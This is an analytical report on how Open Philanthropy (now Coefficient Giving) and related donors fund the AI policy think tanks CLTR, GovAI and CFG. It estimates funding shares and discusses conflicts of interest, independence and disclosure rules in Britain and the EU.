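The transfer removed the prospect of personal profit but may not have removed the conflict of interest. If the unnamed organisation funds AI safety rather than something unrelated, the groups it supports will still be better off when Anthropic's share price rises. Naming the organisation would let outsiders find out what it funds.

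Coefficient Giving adopted a clearer rule in October 2026. According to the Against Malaria Foundation, the funder will immediately donate to that charity any shares it receives from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies. By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies it funds. The stated aim of keeping the funder's AI policy work "credibly independent" rests on the critics' premise that owning shares could compromise that work. The rule is an improvement, but it does not identify the organisation that received the couple's Anthropic stake.

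A broader dependence on the industry would remain even if Coefficient Giving owned no shares. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, a projection that depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI therefore increasingly depends on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, was one of the groups OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Much of the $40 billion might go to causes unrelated to AI, so the worry is more about the future than about present grants.

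Critics disagree about what these ties do. Byline Times suggested in 2023 that fear of AI helps large companies keep out competitors. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) complained that the movement is too close to the companies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published the same month, described an "acrimonious split" between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. On the day of the share sale, Moskovitz said that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. His statement is hard to explain as an attempt to protect an investment, but it does not answer questions about the years when he held one.

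The issue extends beyond Britain and Brussels. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that a supposedly independent panel had close ties to donors who had funded the AI companies it assessed.

### What moved British policy in 2023

The British government had several other reasons to take up AI in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) describes the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visiting Sunak in Downing Street in May 2023. Hundreds of scientists and technology executives then signed a one-sentence letter that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. When Sunak announced an international AI summit in June, policymakers were already "in a state of panic", according to *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit*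 (ITPro Today, 2023). *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that by October Sunak wanted other countries to declare that AI could cause "catastrophic harm".

The release of ChatGPT explains why a prime minister would want an AI policy, but not why Sunak emphasised catastrophe over jobs or discrimination. Research funded by Open Philanthropy could have influenced that emphasis, since by 2023 the organisation had supported people working on catastrophic risk for years. But the company executives who signed the letter were also warning of catastrophe, and they had direct access to Sunak.

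CLTR received its grant after Sunak had left office, so that grant cannot explain his policy. Most of GovAI's known funding from Open Philanthropy also came too late to affect it. If Open Philanthropy's money influenced Sunak's plans, it probably did so through older grants to researchers, including $13 million that Tiratelli says Moskovitz gave to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where GovAI began.

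The articles by Tiratelli and Byline Times lack stronger evidence, such as a draft of the summit agenda that borrowed from a funded group's paper or an official's account of a briefing that changed a decision. They also cite no meeting records showing that funded advisers had persuaded ministers before the companies arrived.

A comparison with Brussels also weakens the claim that money alone explains policy. The known grants for work there are tiny compared with the British ones, yet the EU wrote rules for general-purpose models into the AI Act. Britain had repeatedly delayed its own AI bill by the time Narayan took office. Transformer reports suggestions that ministers feared angering the Trump administration. Other donors and the EU's greater willingness to regulate complicate the comparison, but it suggests that the grants were neither necessary for a law nor enough to secure one.

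AI companies had more direct influence. The AI Now Institute says that companies set or helped to set many of the standards for testing models at the British and American AI safety institutes. It also points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision within fifteen months. An account of British policy that covers only philanthropic grants would leave out the companies, which had more money at stake.

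Some campaigns about AI risk may have no connection to Open Philanthropy. Fortune (2026) reported that London politicians pushed in July 2026 for AI to be formally recognised as a security threat, a cause linked to the campaign group ControlAI. ControlAI may have other funders, and its concern about superintelligence is not evidence that Open Philanthropy gave it a grant.

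## How independent the funded groups are

CLTR, GovAI and CFG call themselves independent. That can mean that a group is free from government, from AI companies or from any single donor, or that it reaches its own conclusions and does not simply share its funders' outlook. A think tank could refuse all company money and still depend on one foundation, or have twenty donors who share the same outlook.

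### What the groups promise

In April 2024, four months before Open Philanthropy's award, CLTR required donors to accept in writing that they would have no influence over the outcomes of its work. It also described itself as non-partisan. The condition applies to both companies and foundations. It gives CLTR clear grounds to refuse a donor who wants to dictate a conclusion, but it can't stop staff from considering which work a large donor would want to keep funding.

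Under its *Conflict of interest* policy, GovAI "does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations", which excludes AI companies for now. It also promises to refuse any donation it believes might compromise its independence or accuracy. GovAI evidently does not believe this of Open Philanthropy's money, because it discloses in the same policy that most of its funding up to then had come from Open Philanthropy. Staff with a moderate conflict of interest must withdraw from a decision, and those with a strong one must also keep their opinions on it to themselves.

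That policy dates from when GovAI was legally part of Effective Ventures, the charity that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The trustees of Effective Ventures had final authority over GovAI, which is a closer tie than a grant. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation. The policy also discusses Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, who chaired its advisory board while working for DeepMind. Dafoe is not one of the five board members listed in the 2025 report.

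CFG's *Funding principles* rule out "primary funding" from governments or corporations, and any funding from political parties. They allow smaller sums from governments and corporations, such as the British government money for CFG's project on solar geoengineering. CFG elsewhere describes its funding as "entirely philanthropic", which is not quite right while a government agency pays for a project. The ban on money from parties does not cover donors who also give to parties, and CFG discloses that one of its seed funders, the Dreamery Foundation, has backed pro-climate and pro-European parties in the Netherlands, in Germany and at European level.

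None of these rules deals with a shared outlook, and it is hard to see how a rule could.

### Governments and AI companies

GovAI takes no donations from AI companies but works closely with them. In 2025 its researchers gave companies feedback on their safety frameworks, the policies that state which risks a developer will not accept and how it will avoid them. Some of its former fellows took jobs at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A group with these ties has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies even if they don't fund it.

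GovAI's publications are nonetheless often inconvenient for AI companies. One paper criticises safety policies that let a company weaken its precautions because a competitor has released a risky model. Another sets out how outsiders could check whether companies keep their safety commitments. A report on Britain recommends a regulator for advanced AI. GovAI's board includes Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were on the OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. On this evidence, GovAI is reasonably independent of the companies.

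Its relationship with governments is closer. GovAI lends staff to the British technology department and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In early 2026 GovAI's board included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Uuk names as chair of the AI Act's scientific panel. The board seat connects the panel's chair to a group that relies on Coefficient Giving, though it is not a grant to him. GovAI has therefore had a larger role in Brussels than the small grants for work there would suggest.

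CLTR's recent plans suggest that it is willing to disagree publicly with ministers, even though it depends on access to officials. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $100,000 grant for CLTR to run opinion polls and a press operation in defence of Britain's AI safety institutions, when political support for them had weakened. CLTR is still defending part of the government, though not necessarily on behalf of the ministers in charge.

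### GovAI's dependence on one funder

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025. Its annual report names its main donors but doesn't give its total income or how much each donor gave, so any estimate of Open Philanthropy's share of the funding has to compare Open Philanthropy's grants with GovAI's spending.

Open Philanthropy is known to have awarded GovAI $3,436,820 in February 2025 and $2,800,000 in June, a total of $6,236,820. If GovAI spent all of this in 2025 and none of Open Philanthropy's earlier money, Open Philanthropy paid for 52 per cent of GovAI's work that year.

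That figure changes a good deal with the assumptions:

- If GovAI kept half of the June grant for 2026, the share falls to 41 per cent.
- If GovAI also spent in 2025 the whole $3.5 million awarded in October and November 2024, the share rises to 82 per cent.
- The May 2025 grant, whose amount is missing from Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025), would add about 8 points for each $1 million.

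The estimate for 2024 is similar. GovAI's spending almost doubled in 2025, so it must have spent about $6 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy awarded it $3.5 million that year, equal to 58 per cent of that spending. Both estimates fit GovAI's older statement that most of its money came from Open Philanthropy. Both also exceed the 50 per cent limit that many leading grantees want on funding from any one donor.

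No other known donor gives GovAI nearly as much as Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's funding for 2025 was $756,000, of which only $60,000 came without a matching condition, according to Longterm Wiki. Even the full amount would cover only 6 per cent of GovAI's spending. GovAI had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025 and would probably have to let many of them go if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, which everyone there can work out without the funder saying so.

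### CLTR and the match

Even this sort of estimate is impossible for CLTR, because its turnover is unreported. Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a summary of company filings under CLTR's legal name, shows that at the end of November 2024 it had 15 employees, up from eight a year before, and £3.84 million in cash. Its liabilities almost equalled its assets, leaving net assets of £272. Those liabilities are probably grants for future work, which accountants record as owed until the group does the work. If so, CLTR had plenty of money for its planned work but almost no reserve of its own if it quarrelled with a donor.

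The grant's share of CLTR's budget can be roughly estimated for the year to November 2025. Spread evenly, the fixed £4 million comes to £1.33 million a year. Tiratelli put CLTR's funding at over £2 million a year in 2023, and the grant would cover two-thirds of a £2 million budget. CLTR has grown since then, and the grant would cover 44 per cent of a £3 million budget. Any match funding would come on top of this.

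Open Philanthropy promised one pound for each pound that CLTR raised elsewhere, up to £3 million. If other donors give *D* million pounds and *D* is no more than 3, Open Philanthropy gives 4 + *D* million pounds and the total is 4 + 2*D* million. Open Philanthropy's share of the total is therefore (4 + *D*) / (4 + 2*D*).

| Other donors give | Open Philanthropy gives | Total | Open Philanthropy's share |
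|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £4m | £4m | 100% |
| £1m | £5m | £6m | 83% |
| £3m | £7m | £10m | 70% |
| £7m | £7m | £14m | 50% |

CLTR would have to raise £7 million elsewhere, more than twice what the funder will match, to bring the share down to half.

The match encourages CLTR to find other donors, but whether it makes CLTR more independent depends on what those donors would have done without it. If they give £3 million only because of the match, Open Philanthropy's share of the funding falls from 100 to 70 per cent. If they would have given the £3 million anyway, the match makes CLTR more dependent on Open Philanthropy, raising its share from 57 per cent (£4 million out of £7 million) to 70. CLTR has more money in either case.

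### The other donors

Several of CLTR's and GovAI's other donors belong to the same network as Open Philanthropy, their main donor. Open Philanthropy gave Founders Pledge $1.5 million in 2020, and had made an earlier grant to the charity because it wanted to support effective altruism. Founders Pledge's members are entrepreneurs with their own money, so its $100,000 for CLTR is not simply Moskovitz's money passed on. But its judgment about which groups deserve support is not fully independent of Open Philanthropy's.

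Jaan Tallinn's money is more independent because it comes from a different fortune, and he could keep paying if Coefficient Giving stopped. But he has ties to more than one of CLTR's donors. He supplies the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, and he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk. The institute's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* records $769,000 in general support for CLTR.

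The clearest outsider among CLTR's known funders is the private foundation that gave it more than £1 million. The foundation works mainly on impact investing, social responsibility and grants to help low- and middle-income countries, according to EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. The same entry lists $100,000 from the Powoki Foundation, which also supports CFG, although CFG's core donors differ from CLTR's.

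Coefficient Giving's staff also advise other donors, so the 70 per cent in the match example may understate their influence. If £1 million of the £3 million from elsewhere came from donors who followed their advice, 80 per cent of the £10 million would reflect one team's judgement. It isn't known how much of CLTR's outside money, if any, comes from such donors.

### CFG as a contrast

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) avoids Open Philanthropy's money but still depends on a few people. In 2025 it had income of €5.58 million and spent €7.28 million. It covered the shortfall of €1.7 million, 23 per cent of its spending, from reserves that its early donors had built up. Reserves of that size give CFG time to replace a donor, and CLTR seems to lack that time, but CFG cannot run them down every year. It now plans to stay at its present size and find more sources of income.

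CFG's annual report does not break down its income by donor, so the Dreamery Foundation's share is unknown. Who controls CFG matters more. Schuurman, the CFG co-founder behind Dreamery, also chairs CFG's board, which gives a core donor formal authority over the group. Nobody from Open Philanthropy is known to have had similar authority over CLTR or GovAI. By this measure, CFG is less independent of Dreamery than the two British groups are of Open Philanthropy.

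### Selection and control

There is little sign that Open Philanthropy controls what CLTR and GovAI publish. Two directors joined CLTR's board three months after the award, and one left at the end of 2024, but nothing in Endole's summary connects any of them to the funder. GovAI's board has closer links. Toner once worked at Open Philanthropy, and the Washington research centre she now leads has received large grants from it. Toby Ord works at the Oxford AI governance initiative, another grantee. Their ties to the funder are through career and outlook, and neither is a current employee.

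The type of grant also makes direct control less likely. Open Philanthropy gave CLTR general support, which lets a group choose its subjects and change them later. CLTR must spend its Founders Pledge grant on polling and communications, and project money like this gives the donor a say in the subject before the work begins. With general support, the donor's main power is to refuse the next grant, and a three-year award like CLTR's delays that decision. GovAI received awards in five months between October 2024 and June 2025, so the funder had many more chances to reconsider.

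GovAI seems to have used this freedom. In 2025 it published one study that found data centres cost about the same to build in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States, and another that found AI sped up legal work by 34 to 140 per cent on most of the tasks tested. Neither seems likely to have qualified under Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance proposals, which focused on catastrophic risk.

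Other GovAI research is much closer to the funder's concerns. Luca Righetti estimated that if AI helped many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the estimate and reached similar central estimates, all with high uncertainty. The assumptions are public, so a sceptic can dispute them. None of the titles in GovAI's list of 2025 publications suggests a direct challenge to the view that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This could be deference to the funder, but more likely people who doubt the danger don't apply to work at GovAI.

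A funder can shape a debate without giving any instructions, simply by choosing which groups to support. Suppose five AI policy groups think catastrophe is the most urgent problem and five think discrimination is, and a funder worried about catastrophe supports the first five. No group changes its opinion, but ministers now hear one view from large, well-staffed organisations and the other from groups that can hardly afford a researcher. CLTR's written condition doesn't prevent this, because the funder chooses the groups before anyone signs.

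Training also makes the groups more likely to agree, because groups that recruit from the same small pool tend to hold similar positions even if they never discuss them. In 2025, GovAI accepted fewer than one in 200 of the 18,000 applicants for its three-month fellowships. About 60 per cent of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later. At least one of its visiting researchers moved to CLTR in 2025.

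Some of them do coordinate. Part of CLTR's work under the Founders Pledge grant is "coordinated messaging across pro-safety organizations". Founders Pledge also gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit that helps about 130 organisations in AI policy and biosecurity share information and align their strategies. Campaigners on most subjects do the same, and it isn't improper. But a minister who gets the same advice from several of these groups should not treat it as several independent opinions.

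### What the groups must disclose

British law requires very little of think tanks. The lobbying act of 2014 set up a register for consultant lobbyists, who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. A think tank that argues for its own views does not have to join, however much a donor pays for the work. Government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but these do not show who funds those organisations. The foreign influence scheme that began in 2025 covers arrangements with foreign states, so it does not apply to a grant from a private American foundation.

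Company law requires little further disclosure, as CLTR's missing turnover figure shows. GovAI's parent body appears to be an American corporation with a British subsidiary. American charities must make public their tax returns, which show total revenue, but they can usually withhold donors' names.

Centre Think Tank's *Following the money* (2025) proposes a new body to oversee the transparency of think tank funding in Britain, official guidance on naming funders, and proper regulation of lobbying. It is partly concerned with "dark money" from the United States in debates on climate change and welfare. That label does not fit CLTR or GovAI, which name their main funders voluntarily, but neither discloses how much of its income each funder provides.

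The EU requires more disclosure. Under a 2021 agreement between the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, organisations that try to influence EU policy, including think tanks, must join the Transparency Register before they can do certain things, such as meet commissioners. A registered group that does not represent commercial interests must declare its budget and its main types of funding. It must also name each donor whose contribution exceeds both €10,000 and a tenth of the budget, and state the amount.

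CFG publishes its registration number, but GovAI's annual report doesn't include one, although GovAI staff worked on the AI Act in 2025. GovAI may still be registered, and the rules exempt expertise that an EU institution specifically requests, which could cover some of the work on the Act.

The EU rule would be worth copying in Britain. Applied to GovAI's 2025 spending, it would require the group to publish how much it received from Coefficient Giving, the most important figure missing from its annual report. It would not cover smaller donors such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose 6 per cent contribution would fall below the threshold. Nor would it cover a dozen like-minded donors if each gave 5 per cent.
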